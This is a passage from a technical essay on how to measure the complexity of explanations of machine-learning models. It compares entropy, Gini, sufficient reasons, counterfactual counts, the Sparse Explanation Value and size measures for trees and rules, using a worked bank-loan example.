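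It would be easy to conclude from their table that entropy is a poor measure, because it includes two measures named after Shannon entropy and records both as failing every criterion. Neither of them is Bhatt's entropy, however. Both formulas involve squared values, and this makes a real difference. Take attributions of 10, 1 and 0, and move 0.4 from the second feature to the third, giving 10, 0.6 and 0.4. This is a Robin Hood transfer, so complexity should rise. Bhatt's entropy does rise, from 0.30 to 0.37. But if we square the values before computing the shares, entropy falls from 0.056 to 0.036, because the two small values nearly vanish next to 100. (One entry in the table also looks like a slip. The Shannon measure that uses squared shares cannot change when we multiply every value by the same number, so it should pass the scaling test.)

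Hurley and Rickard did not test Bhatt's entropy, but we can work out the results ourselves, treating lower entropy as greater sparsity.

Entropy satisfies the scaling criterion because multiplying every attribution by the same number doesn't change the shares. It satisfies the Robin Hood criterion because the curve −p ln p is concave, so making two unequal shares more equal raises their combined entropy. It satisfies the rising tide criterion for the same reason, since adding a constant to every attribution pulls all the shares towards 1/N. The Bill Gates criterion then follows from Hurley and Rickard's theorem.

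Entropy meets four of the six criteria. It fails cloning because copying the list halves every share and doubles the number of shares, which adds ln 2 to the entropy. It fails babies because adding a zero to the list leaves the entropy unchanged.

Subtracting the entropy H from ln N fixes both failures. Economists call the result, ln N − H, the Theil index. Cloning adds ln 2 to both terms, so the difference stays the same, and adding a zero increases only ln N, so the index rises. The Theil index therefore meets all six criteria, as Gini does. But it ranks lists of the same length exactly as entropy does, so B is sparser than A by the Theil index, while A is sparser than B by Gini. So the six criteria are not enough to determine which of A and B is simpler.

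### Explanations are not populations

There is also some reason to doubt that criteria for wealth suit explanations at all.

The Babies criterion, which says that adding zeros should increase concentration, is the least convincing. A country in which two people own everything is more unequal if it has a hundred inhabitants than if it has five, because the people with nothing still need to eat. But a condition that contributed nothing doesn't appear in the applicant's letter. On the other hand, an auditor might want to know that 98 of a lender's 100 inputs made no difference. Gini is a reasonable measure of how selective the attribution is among the available inputs, but the applicant cares about how many are left to read, which entropy or a count measures better.

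Cloning is harder to judge, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it somewhat controversial. They defend it by arguing that our estimate of sparsity should settle as we draw more values from one distribution. But the bank's five conditions are not a sample from a larger population. If the bank had ten conditions and the applicant failed eight, with equal contributions, the Gini index would still be 0.2, even though the letter would be twice as long. Cloning makes much more sense for images. If we store the same heat map at double the resolution, each pixel becomes four pixels with a quarter of the weight each. The Gini index stays the same, as it should, but e^H quadruples even though the picture looks the same. The criterion is therefore suitable when the copies result only from how the explanation is stored, but not when people have to read each one separately.

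The Robin Hood property implies that equal contributions are more complex than unequal ones with the same total. If the four failed conditions had contributed 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.25 each, entropy would fall from 1.39 to 1.28 and Gini would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Both measures would count the new list as simpler, although equal contributions are easier to grasp. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies the classification of satellite and aerial images, lists the penalty for evenly spread attributions as a key limitation of the Gini index and warns that complexity scores can underestimate the quality of an explanation. For example, if a model labels a photograph "forest" because there are trees everywhere, a faithful map should be spread out.

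Some researchers also report a different kind of entropy, which is lower when features have equal values. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both the entropy of the contributions and the entropy of a map's histogram, which depends on how many pixels have each shade of grey. Histogram entropy would be 0.50 for the bank's list, which has four equal values and one zero. For 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 it would be 1.61, the maximum for five features. Histogram entropy also has a weakness, because a completely uniform map gets a perfect score of 0, but it better reflects how hard the list is to describe. Papers that report "entropy" should therefore specify which kind.

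Scaling and rising tide cause less trouble. Scaling discards the size of the total effect, which is harmless when the candidate explanations are for the same output. Rising tide is useful for noisy image maps, where noise adds a little to the absolute attribution of nearly every pixel.

### Sparser attributions from a different model

We can also train a model to have sparser attributions. Chalasani and colleagues did this in 2020 with adversarial training, which was developed for another purpose. This method slightly alters each training input in the way that most harms the model's performance, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

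This effect on attributions is easiest to see in a model with a single layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can shift every input by up to ε does the most damage by shifting each one the full ε in the direction that lowers the model's score for the right answer. This reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Larger weights therefore make the attack more damaging, and training shrinks the weights on features whose connection with the answer is too weak to offset that damage. Chalasani and colleagues prove this for an average step of training, though not for the finished model. They then use integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradient along a path from the reference input to the actual one. In a single-layer model, this method gives each feature an attribution proportional to its weight times its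 distance from the reference, so small weights lead to small attributions.

For comparison, they trained models with L1 regularization, which directly penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. The table shows how much the average Gini index rose and how much accuracy fell, both relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy lost | L1: Gini gain | L1: accuracy lost |
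|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

L1 regularization increased the sparsity of attributions about as much as adversarial training did on the two tabular datasets, where the models had a single layer, but much less on the three image datasets, which needed deep networks. Sparse weights evidently do not guarantee sparse attributions in networks with many layers.

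The gains are hard to compare across datasets because Gini depends on N. An increase of 0.06 reduces N(1 − G) by 0.06 × N, which is about 47 pixels for MNIST (N = 784) and about 7 features for Mushroom (N = 120).

The single-layer proof did not explain the results for images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with two layers. It analyses a close relative of adversarial training as the network and the dataset grow and the attacks shrink. In the limit, among the most accurate classifiers, training selects one that minimizes a combination of its complexity and the average sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to push many entries to zero or close to it, which would make gradient maps sparse. In experiments, the researchers found the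 expected effect with both a threshold measure and the Hoyer measure. The proof does not yet cover the deep networks that people use in practice.

Sparser attributions may also be less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under input noise, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

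More importantly, adversarial training produces a new model, which makes different mistakes and has sparser attributions, so it does not give a simpler explanation of the original model. Similarly, a bank could shorten its refusal letters by dropping two conditions from its lending policy. The new policy might be a good idea, but the shorter letters would not explain a refusal made under the old one.

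### Averaging several explanations

Averaging attribution methods that disagree about the same model can increase complexity. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method assigns −1 to the first of two features and 0 to the second, while another assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Each explanation uses one feature and has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. Their average assigns −0.5 and 0.5 and has an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible for two features. The added complexity reflects uncertainty about which method is right and is not evidence that the model uses both features.

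Bhatt and colleagues propose two ways to combine explanations without making them more complex. The first starts from each explanation and moves towards the average, one feature at a time, keeping only the moves that reduce entropy. It also searches the same way from the average towards each explanation. The second takes weighted averages of pairs of explanations, keeps the ones with the lowest entropy and repeats the process.

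On one MNIST image, the attribution from the best single method had an entropy of 3.688. The feature-by-feature search reduced this to 3.575 and the pairwise search to 3.208. Attributions spread evenly over about 40, 36 and 25 pixels would have the same three entropies.

The result of the pairwise search is less reassuring than it looks, because a weighted average of two explanations can have lower entropy than both only if they give some feature opposite signs, which cancel. For example, one method might give income and debt −0.5 each, while another gives income −0.5 and debt +0.5. Their equal-weight average keeps income and drops debt, so its entropy is 0. The applicant would get a very simple letter that leaves out debt because the two methods gave it opposite signs.

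Bhatt and colleagues averaged the Shapley values of a case's nearest neighbours, mainly to stop explanations from changing abruptly between similar inputs. This reduced sensitivity on all three datasets they tested, but its effect on entropy was mixed. Entropy fell from 1.36 to 1.24 on the Iris flower data, which has four features, and hardly changed on census data. On hospital records with seventeen features, it rose from 2.33 to 2.61, equivalent to an increase from about 10 equally weighted features to nearly 14.

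## Counting the inputs that settle or reverse a decision

Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the list of attributions, so we can't use them to determine whether the decision would stay the same if the low-ranked features changed. To find out, we have to run the model again. We can hold some inputs fixed, vary the rest, and count how many must be fixed to settle the decision. Or we can change inputs until the decision reverses and count how many we changed.

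### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez rank the features by the size of their attributions, hold the top k at their actual values and let the others vary. *Effective complexity* is the smallest k that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance ε:

k* = min k such that E[loss(y*, f) | top k features fixed] < ε

Here y* is the original output and f is the model's output as the other features vary. For the loan, let the loss be 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is the chance of approval. Suppose each condition we leave free is equally likely to hold or fail. If we fix only the applicant's low income, 5 of the 16 remaining combinations (31%) lead to approval. If we fix income and debt, 1 of the 8 remaining combinations (12.5%) does, and if we fix credit history as well, none do. The effective complexity is therefore 3 with a tolerance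 of 5% but 2 with a tolerance of 20%.

The result also depends on the ranking. If a poor attribution method put job tenure first, we would have to fix four features to get below 5%, because the first would be wasted. A high effective complexity can therefore mean that the model uses many features, or just that the attribution ranked them badly.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez show both effects on a formula with six variables, two of which don't affect the output. Three attribution methods each gave non-zero scores to the four active variables. But for the input being explained, one active variable hardly mattered once another was fixed, so two of the methods had an effective complexity of 3. The third, integrated gradients, had 4 because it ranked an important variable too low. On a news article about an attempted coup, all three methods gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but the effective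 complexity was 6 for integrated gradients and 13 and 17 for the others. When the researchers kept only the 6, 13 or 17 words and replaced the rest at random, the classifier gave the same topic about 76% of the time for all three methods, so on this one article six words preserved the topic about as often as seventeen.

### Sufficient reasons, with and without exceptions

If we allow no exceptions and don't restrict ourselves to the top of a ranking, we get the smallest *sufficient reason*. For the loan it has three conditions, such as income, debt and credit history. Two failed conditions aren't enough, because the other three could all hold and the bank would then approve.

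*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three versions of a sufficient reason, which differ in what happens to the inputs outside the set.

- A **robust** reason has to hold for every value those inputs can take within some range. The bank's guarantee is of this kind.
- A **probabilistic** reason has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ when we draw the other inputs from some distribution.
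- A **baseline** reason only has to hold when the other inputs take the values of one reference input.

The weaker versions can be much shorter. If applicants meet each of the other conditions half the time, independently, low income and high debt lead to refusal 87.5% of the time, so they are a probabilistic reason for δ = 0.15. But this depends heavily on the distribution. If 90% of applicants met each of the other conditions, again independently, the bank would refuse only 27% of people with low income and high debt. A letter that says "applicants like you are usually refused" should therefore specify which applicants it means.

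The baseline version depends just as much on the reference. If the reference meets all five conditions, the smallest reason has three conditions. If the reference is the neighbour who meets only the income, debt and job tenure conditions, the smallest reason has one, because the neighbour would be refused after losing any of the three.

### Three conditions and two changes are both right

For counterfactuals, the usual count is the number of inputs that differ between the original case x and the altered case x′. *FCx* (2026), which describes a method for generating counterfactuals, writes it as:

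changes = Σ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ)

Each term is 1 if input i changed and 0 if it didn't.

For our applicant, the smallest guarantee of refusal has three conditions and the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval has two. The sizes can differ because a guarantee is a set of conditions that make approval impossible while they all hold, whereas a set of changes only has to be enough to get the applicant approved. If a set of changes left any guarantee untouched, that guarantee would still force a refusal, so every successful set of changes must alter at least one condition in every guarantee.

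Which number is smaller depends on the bank's policy. The table shows the same applicant, who meets one condition and fails four, under policies that require different numbers of conditions.

| Conditions required | Smallest guarantee of refusal | Fewest changes for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 |

A strict bank can justify a refusal very briefly but has a long list of things for the applicant to fix, and the reverse is true of a lenient bank. Comparing a guarantee from one model with a counterfactual from another therefore mostly measures how strict the two models are.

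### A set that can't shrink may not be the smallest

Suppose another lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and also anyone who has both a low income and high debt. For an applicant with all three problems, the bankruptcy alone guarantees refusal, and so do the low income and high debt together. Both sets are *subset-minimal*, meaning that nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee, but only the bankruptcy is *cardinally minimal*, meaning that no smaller set guarantees refusal. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses these terms for explanations of neural networks.

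The distinction matters because most methods with formal guarantees are designed to achieve only the first property. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with all the inputs and removes one whenever a verifier confirms that the rest still fix the output. If the procedure removes the bankruptcy first, it can then remove neither income nor debt, but if it removes income first, it ends with only the bankruptcy. If the lender's second rule had required twenty separate problems, an unlucky order would have produced a reason with twenty conditions when one was enough.

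Our original bank doesn't have this difficulty, because its conditions count equally. Removing conditions in any order leaves three failed ones, though the order affects which three. The applicant could receive any of four equally short guarantees, and any of six pairs of changes.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, turned these counts into a score for individual decisions, the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV). It needs a reference input that gets the opposite decision, usually an average or typical member of that group. The score has two directions:

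- **SEV−** starts from the applicant and counts the fewest features that have to take the reference's values before the decision reverses.
- **SEV+** starts from the reference and counts the fewest features that have to take the applicant's values before the reference gets the applicant's decision.

SEV− is a counterfactual count in which inputs can change only to the reference's values. SEV+ is the size of the smallest baseline reason, so it can be smaller than the smallest full guarantee but never larger. With the ideal applicant as reference, our applicant has an SEV− of 2 and an SEV+ of 3. With the neighbour as reference, SEV+ falls to 1 and SEV− stays at 2.

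Sun and colleagues computed both scores on six datasets for four kinds of model: logistic regression with two penalties, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. None of these models had been trained to give short explanations. The ranges below cover the models' averages.

| Dataset and prediction | Inputs | Average SEV− | Average SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 14 | 1.13–1.21 | 1.96–2.97 |
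| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.13–1.53 | 1.01–1.12 |
| German Credit (default) | 20 | 1.29–1.74 | 1.00–1.10 |
| FICO (late payment) | 23 | 2.46–3.58 | 1.00–1.28 |
| MIMIC-III (death in hospital) | 14 | 1.14–1.21 | 4.27–5.26 |
| Diabetes (readmission), logistic regression only | 33 | 1.49–1.53 | 1.00 |

(The published diabetes figures for the other two models match the FICO figures to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

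Reversing a decision takes at least one feature change, so an average of 1.21 means that one change was enough for at least 79% of decisions. That holds for every model on Adult and MIMIC-III. FICO is the main exception, averaging about 2.5 to 3.5 changes.

The two directions often give different counts. On MIMIC-III, making one reading typical would usually reverse a prediction of death, but producing that prediction for an otherwise typical patient took four or five of the patient's readings. On FICO, by contrast, one bad value was usually enough to make a typical low-risk borrower look risky, but people the model classified as risky needed several improvements to reverse that prediction. A claim that "most models already have sparse explanations" is therefore true of some datasets in only one direction.

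A model with many nonzero weights can still have short explanations. On the Adult dataset, a logistic regression with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. Sun and colleagues trained another with a penalty for decisions that no single feature could explain. None of its weights were zero, and its average SEV+ was 1.00.

They report that such training reduces accuracy only slightly, which is true for Adult but less so for the other datasets. On the diabetes data, lowering the average SEV− of logistic regression to 1.00 reduced accuracy from 62% to 56%. On FICO, lowering the average for boosted trees from 3.58 to 1.84 reduced accuracy by four percentage points. As with adversarial training, the shorter explanations are of a new model, not the original.

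### Changes that nobody could make

The most obvious objection to counting changes is that a short list may be useless. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who could get a loan by having 15 years of credit history instead of three. That is a single change, but it would require the applicant to have started borrowing at age six.

Part of the problem is that the count ignores how big each change is. On the FICO data, SEV− changed 2.76 features on average, and the largest change averaged 1.81 standard deviations. A well-known method that looks for the nearest case with a different decision changed all 23 features, but the largest change averaged only 0.01 standard deviations. A list of 23 tiny changes would be useless in a letter to an applicant, but the applicant may be unable to make changes as large as those SEV− lists.

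Searching for any case that gets the other decision can also produce nonsense. In the 2024 paper that introduced SEV, Sun and colleagues applied a method called DiCE to a model that predicts reoffending. DiCE's explanation for one defendant was that the prediction would improve if their number of juvenile crimes rose from one to five. SEV− only moves towards a typical low-risk person, so it instead reduced prior offences from two to one, although nobody can undo a past offence.

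One reply is to forbid changes to certain features. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and sex in a linear model of reoffending, the average count was 3.20, and 34% of the predictions couldn't be reversed. Retraining the model to respect the restriction lowered these figures to 1.28 and 3%, and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. I think the 34% is useful in itself, since it is the share of people who couldn't reverse the original model's prediction under this restriction. Sun and colleagues also warn that leaving features out of explanations can hide a model's bias. For example, an explanation that can't mention sex won't reveal that the model relies on it.

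Another reply is to choose a more suitable reference. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun and colleagues divide the people who got the other decision into clusters and compare each case with the centre of the nearest cluster. For logistic regression on Adult, this cut the average largest change from 22.6 standard deviations to 2.9, while the count rose only from 1.18 to 1.34. On FICO, the count fell from 2.76 to 2.21 and the largest change stayed about the same. They also suggest making further changes until the altered case resembles enough real people. The extra changes make explanations longer, and they acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much resemblance is enough.

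Neither reply accounts for causal links between features. Our applicant might raise their income by taking a better-paid job, but this would reset their job tenure. They would then meet the income and debt conditions but fail the tenure condition, so the bank would refuse them again even though they had done what the letter recommended. Both SEV papers list this as a limitation. Changing linked features together would fix it, but that requires knowing how they are linked.

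### Moving the reference

SEV also depends on which approved customer the applicant is compared with, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone with at least 100, and an applicant has 40. A typical approved customer has 30 more points than the applicant on each of four features, so copying two of that customer's values is enough for approval. A customer who was only just approved might have 15 more points on each feature, so the applicant would need to copy all four.

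Sun and colleagues found this effect on the FICO data. When they moved the reference closer to the boundary between the two decisions, the average SEV− rose from 2.76 to 4.95 for one logistic regression and from 2.46 to 4.57 for the other. (Their table also says that under the original reference only 2.82% of cases in the first model needed three or more changes, and none needed six. That can't be right, because the average would then be below 2.1.)

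They respond that experts should be able to inspect the choice of reference. With a handful of cluster centres, a loan officer can check whether each one describes a sensible customer. They also propose a "flexible" reference, which shifts each feature slightly in the direction that makes the other decision more certain. This sometimes reduced the count substantially without making the explanations less realistic by their measure. But it also gives a lender an easy way to improve its score, because choosing a more impressive reference customer shortens the letters to applicants while increasing the size of the changes they list. An SEV should be reported with its reference and the size of each change, and two models' scores are comparable only if their references are equally far from the boundary, or at least chosen by the same rule.

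### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

For the bank's five conditions, we can check all 32 combinations by hand. With fifty yes-or-no inputs, a proposed reason that fixes ten of them leaves about a trillion combinations to check. Algorithms can avoid checking them one by one for some models, but apparently not for others. The table lists the 2020 results of Barceló and colleagues on smallest reasons and fewest changes, along with their results for two related tasks. All the results are for models with yes-or-no inputs, and "fast" means polynomial time.

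| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes | fast | fast | hard (NP-complete) |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | fast | fast | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | hard (NP-complete) | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Count the combinations that get approved | fast | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

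The first three rows are easy to compute for linear models because each input changes the sum by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we sort the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top until the remaining inputs can't reverse the decision. To find the fewest changes that reverse a tree's decision, an algorithm works up from the leaves and records at each branch how many inputs would have to change to reach the other decision. There is no such shortcut for finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason, because one set of inputs has to block every path to the other decision, and the paths overlap.

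With neural networks, there are very many possible sets of inputs to check, and checking even one is hard. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would probably remain hard even if a machine could solve every NP problem instantly.

Probabilistic reasons depend on the share of combinations that keep the decision, so the last row of the table matters for them. Trees are easier than linear models on this row, so neither is easier to explain in every respect. The difficulty for linear models arises only when the weights are large or very precise numbers, so it doesn't affect the bank's model, whose weights are all equal.

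*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the results since then. Finding the best counterfactual is hard for most kinds of model, including all the ensembles in the survey, which combine the votes of several models. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem NP-complete even for linear models, at least when a neural network judges what is plausible, so a simple model can lose its computational advantage.

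Their table lists smallest sufficient reasons as fast to find for decision trees, which conflicts with the proof by Barceló and colleagues. The conflict probably comes from the difference between the two kinds of minimal set. Checking a reason is fast for trees, so removing inputs one at a time is fast too, but the resulting set may not be the smallest, even though no more inputs can be removed from it.

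### Settling for a good enough explanation

Finding an explanation that is provably close to the smallest one is mostly hard as well. Bassan and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that for neural networks with n inputs, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. Listing every input is always within a factor of n, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to do much better than that in every case.

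Artelt and colleagues proved a similar result for counterfactuals of neural networks, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no inputs. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best. The factor applies to a combined score that adds a penalty for the changes to the squared distance from the requested output, so it doesn't imply that an applicant's letter will be exponentially long. If we already have a reference with the right decision, we can copy all of its values, so we never need more than n changes.

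These results are also about the worst case. When a short explanation exists, we can often find it by trying each feature alone, then each pair, and so on. FICO's 23 inputs form only 2,047 sets of up to three features, though they form about 145,000 sets of up to six. Sun and colleagues search this way, and their median time per explanation for boosted trees was about 0.002 seconds on the reoffending data and 0.16 seconds on FICO. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to aim for useful explanations instead of optimal ones. I agree for a refusal letter, as long as the bank doesn't claim that its three reasons are the fewest possible when its software hasn't established that.

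We can also choose or train a model that makes the search easier. Neural additive models process each input separately and add up the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports that the number of verifier queries needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows only linearly for the basic version of these models. Bassan and colleagues train an ordinary network to produce its own reasons. Along with its prediction, the network outputs a score for each input, and the inputs that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network runs a second time with the other inputs replaced, and training penalizes both a changed prediction and high scores.

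On MNIST images of handwritten digits, the average reason was 1.4% of the image, or about 11 pixels. The prediction stayed the same 99.3% of the time when an attack altered the other pixels. On the much larger ImageNet photographs, reasons averaged 0.46% of the image and took about a ten-thousandth of a second to find, compared with two to four minutes for methods that explain an ordinary network afterwards. But the prediction stayed the same only 81% of the time, and the network's accuracy fell by 4.7 points. One of the slower methods found even smaller reasons, at 0.15% of the image, which preserved the prediction 77% of the time. Another reached 91%, but its reasons included 79% of the image.

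Eleven pixels are enough to identify a digit partly because the attack could change each of the other pixels by at most 0.12. A classifier might often keep its prediction under changes that small even with no pixels fixed. The allowed changes also made a large difference in tests of Anchors, an older method. Its reasons for MNIST held up 97.5% of the time against the attack, but only 16% of the time when the researchers set all the other pixels to zero.

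## Measuring the size of rules, trees and surrogate models

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals each explain one decision, but a rule, a tree or a surrogate model gives an output for many cases. It is therefore a small model itself, and researchers usually measure its complexity by counting its parts. This works reasonably well for comparing two trees or two lists of rules, but badly for comparing a tree with a list of rules, and even the count for a single tree can mislead.

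### Counting the parts

The usual measure of a linear formula's size is its number of non-zero coefficients. The bank's rule becomes a linear formula if we give one point for each condition met and approve anyone with at least three points. This formula has five coefficients and a threshold. The count doesn't reflect how hard the numbers are to work with. Weights of 1.00, 0.97, 1.04, 0.99 and 1.01 with a threshold of 2.9 produce the same 32 decisions and the same count, but they are harder to add up mentally.

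Other formulas need a count of symbols. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst, 2025) assigns 1 point to a feature, a constant, or a plus, minus or times sign, 2 to a division or a square, 3 to a sine or cosine, and 4 to a logarithm, exponential or square root. These weights are a convention, and rewriting a formula can change its total. For example, log(a × b) scores 7, while log a + log b scores 11.

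Researchers measure a tree's size by its depth (the most tests that any case can go through), its number of leaves (the end points, where the tree gives an answer) or its number of nodes (tests and leaves together). Trees of the same depth can differ in size by the other two measures. For example, a tree of depth five can have from 6 to 32 leaves.

Rule sets have the most measures. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, build surrogates from groups of if-then rules. Each group has an outer condition, such as "if the applicant has enough income", which determines whom its rules apply to. They measure:

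- **Number of rules**, and separately the number of groups.
- **Longest rule**, meaning the most conditions in any single outer or inner part.
- **Total conditions**, where an outer condition counts again for every rule in its group.
- **Repeated features**, which appear both in a group's outer condition and in a rule inside it.
- **Rule overlap**, the number of cases that satisfy two rules at once, added up over all pairs of rules.

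They cap the number of rules, the number of groups and the length of the longest rule. They penalize the other three measures, along with disagreement with the original model, in a weighted sum like the one LIME uses. *How do I fool you?* (2019), a study of explanations that mislead people into trusting a model, minimizes many of the same quantities, so a good score is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

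Papers also differ in how they summarize these counts. According to DFKI's catalogue, some average the conditions per rule, some add them up and some take the maximum. One rule with three conditions and ten rules with three conditions each have the same average and the same maximum.

### One loan rule, six sizes

The table shows the bank's policy in six formats, each of which gives the right decision for all 32 kinds of applicant. The lists of rules contain only rules for approval, and the bank refuses anyone who satisfies none of them.

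| Format | Parts | Conditions to read |
|---|---|---|
| "At least three of five" | 1 rule | 5 |
| One point each, approve at three | 5 coefficients, 1 threshold | 5 |
| Plain list of if-then rules | 10 rules | 30 |
| Rules grouped by income | 2 groups, 10 rules | 26 |
| Decision tree | 20 leaves | 19 |
| If-then rules that never overlap | 10 rules | 45 |

The plain list needs one rule for each set of three conditions, and no shorter list of this kind is exact. Its rules overlap heavily. Someone who meets all five conditions satisfies all ten rules, so there is no single reason for their approval. We can remove the overlap by reading the rules off the tree, which tests one condition at a time and stops once three have held or three have failed. But this raises the total number of conditions from 30 to 45, so the list improves on one measure of simplicity and gets worse on another.

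In the grouped version, applicants with enough income need any two of the other four conditions, and everyone else needs three. Written out, this version has 26 conditions, but Lakkaraju and colleagues would count 34 because they count the income condition once for each of the ten rules.

The gap in length between formats grows quickly. "At least six of eleven" is still one line, but the plain list would need 462 rules with 2,772 conditions in total. The number of conditions therefore depends on the format as well as the policy, so we should compare counts only between explanations in the same format.

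Matching a model exactly also takes a longer explanation in some formats. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) notes that longer rules cover fewer cases, so a surrogate needs more of them. Each three-condition rule on the plain list covers 4 of the 32 kinds of applicant, while a two-condition rule covers 8. Suppose we approve anyone who meets two of the income, debt and credit history conditions, or who has both no missed payments and long job tenure. That takes four rules and cuts the list from 30 conditions to 8. The shorter list approves everyone the bank approves, but it also wrongly approves four kinds of applicant who meet exactly two conditions, so agreement falls from 100% to 87.5%. In the one-line format, the same approximation would be longer than the exact rule.

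### Five leaves and five coefficients

A surrogate tree with five leaves and a surrogate formula with five coefficients both have a size of five, but they are not equally complex.

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) points out that a regression can't have more coefficients than there are features, while a tree can keep growing. For the bank, five coefficients is the maximum, but a tree with five leaves is very small. It has only four tests, so it can't include all five conditions.

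Some policies suit a tree much better than a formula that adds up points. For example, a lender might approve low-debt applicants who have enough income and high-debt applicants who have long job tenure. A tree needs four leaves for this policy, but no formula that adds up points for the three conditions can represent it. The lender would approve a low-debt applicant with enough income but short tenure, and a high-debt applicant with long tenure but too little income. If these two swapped income and tenure, the lender would refuse both, but their combined points would stay the same, so their scores could not both drop below the cutoff.

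Trees and formulas also differ in the work they take to use. We follow only one path through a tree, but we use every coefficient in a formula each time.

Jo and colleagues propose *decision complexity* as a way to compare different kinds of model. It is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a tree they count the nodes, and for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) they count the nodes in every tree. For a linear model they count the features plus any constant term, and for a neural network they count the connections. For a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the answer of the most similar past cases, the score is the size of the training data. The table gives some of their scores on three datasets, along with their judgement of how easily a person could work through each model.

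| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit | Ease of working through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | High |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-high |
| Tree grown by a standard method | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-low |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

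The scale correctly places small trees near the bottom and forests at the top. Between these extremes, its scores often contradict the judgements in the last column. On COMPAS and Adult, the neural network scores as simpler than the grown tree and far simpler than nearest neighbours, although Jo and colleagues consider the network the hardest of the three to follow.

One cause is that the counting rules don't quite match the definition. A prediction from the bank's tree uses at most 6 nodes (five tests and a leaf), but the tree's decision complexity is 39 because every node counts. The points formula scores 6, so the tree is as simple as the formula if we count only the nodes on its longest path, but more than six times as complex if we count them all. A nearest-neighbour model that stored all 32 kinds of applicant would score 32 and count as simpler than the tree. The linear count also ignores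 sparsity, because it includes features whose coefficients are zero.

We could instead count the steps a person carries out. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) describes one such measure, the runtime operation count, which is the number of arithmetic or true-or-false operations needed to follow a model. For our applicant, the tree takes three tests if it starts with conditions they fail, and the formula takes four additions and a comparison. This count is a closer measure of effort, but it treats an addition and a test as equally hard.

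Islam and colleagues' own score uses the reciprocal of the number of cognitive chunks, so, oddly, going from one chunk to two lowers the score more than going from two to a hundred. Any common scale needs a defensible weight for each kind of part, and description length is an attempt to provide one by measuring everything in bits.

### Measuring the model's behaviour

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three measures that avoid the problem of formats because they depend only on how a model's output responds to its inputs. All six versions of the loan rule therefore get the same scores.

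**Features used** is the number of features that can change a prediction. The method replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and checks whether any output changes. In a test on housing data, the count exactly matched the number of features in the trees with 500 sampled cases, and was off by 0.28 on average with 10.

**Interaction strength** is the share of the model's behaviour that we miss if we treat each feature separately. They estimate each feature's main effect, which is how the output changes on average as that feature changes, and add the main effects together to get a simplified model m:

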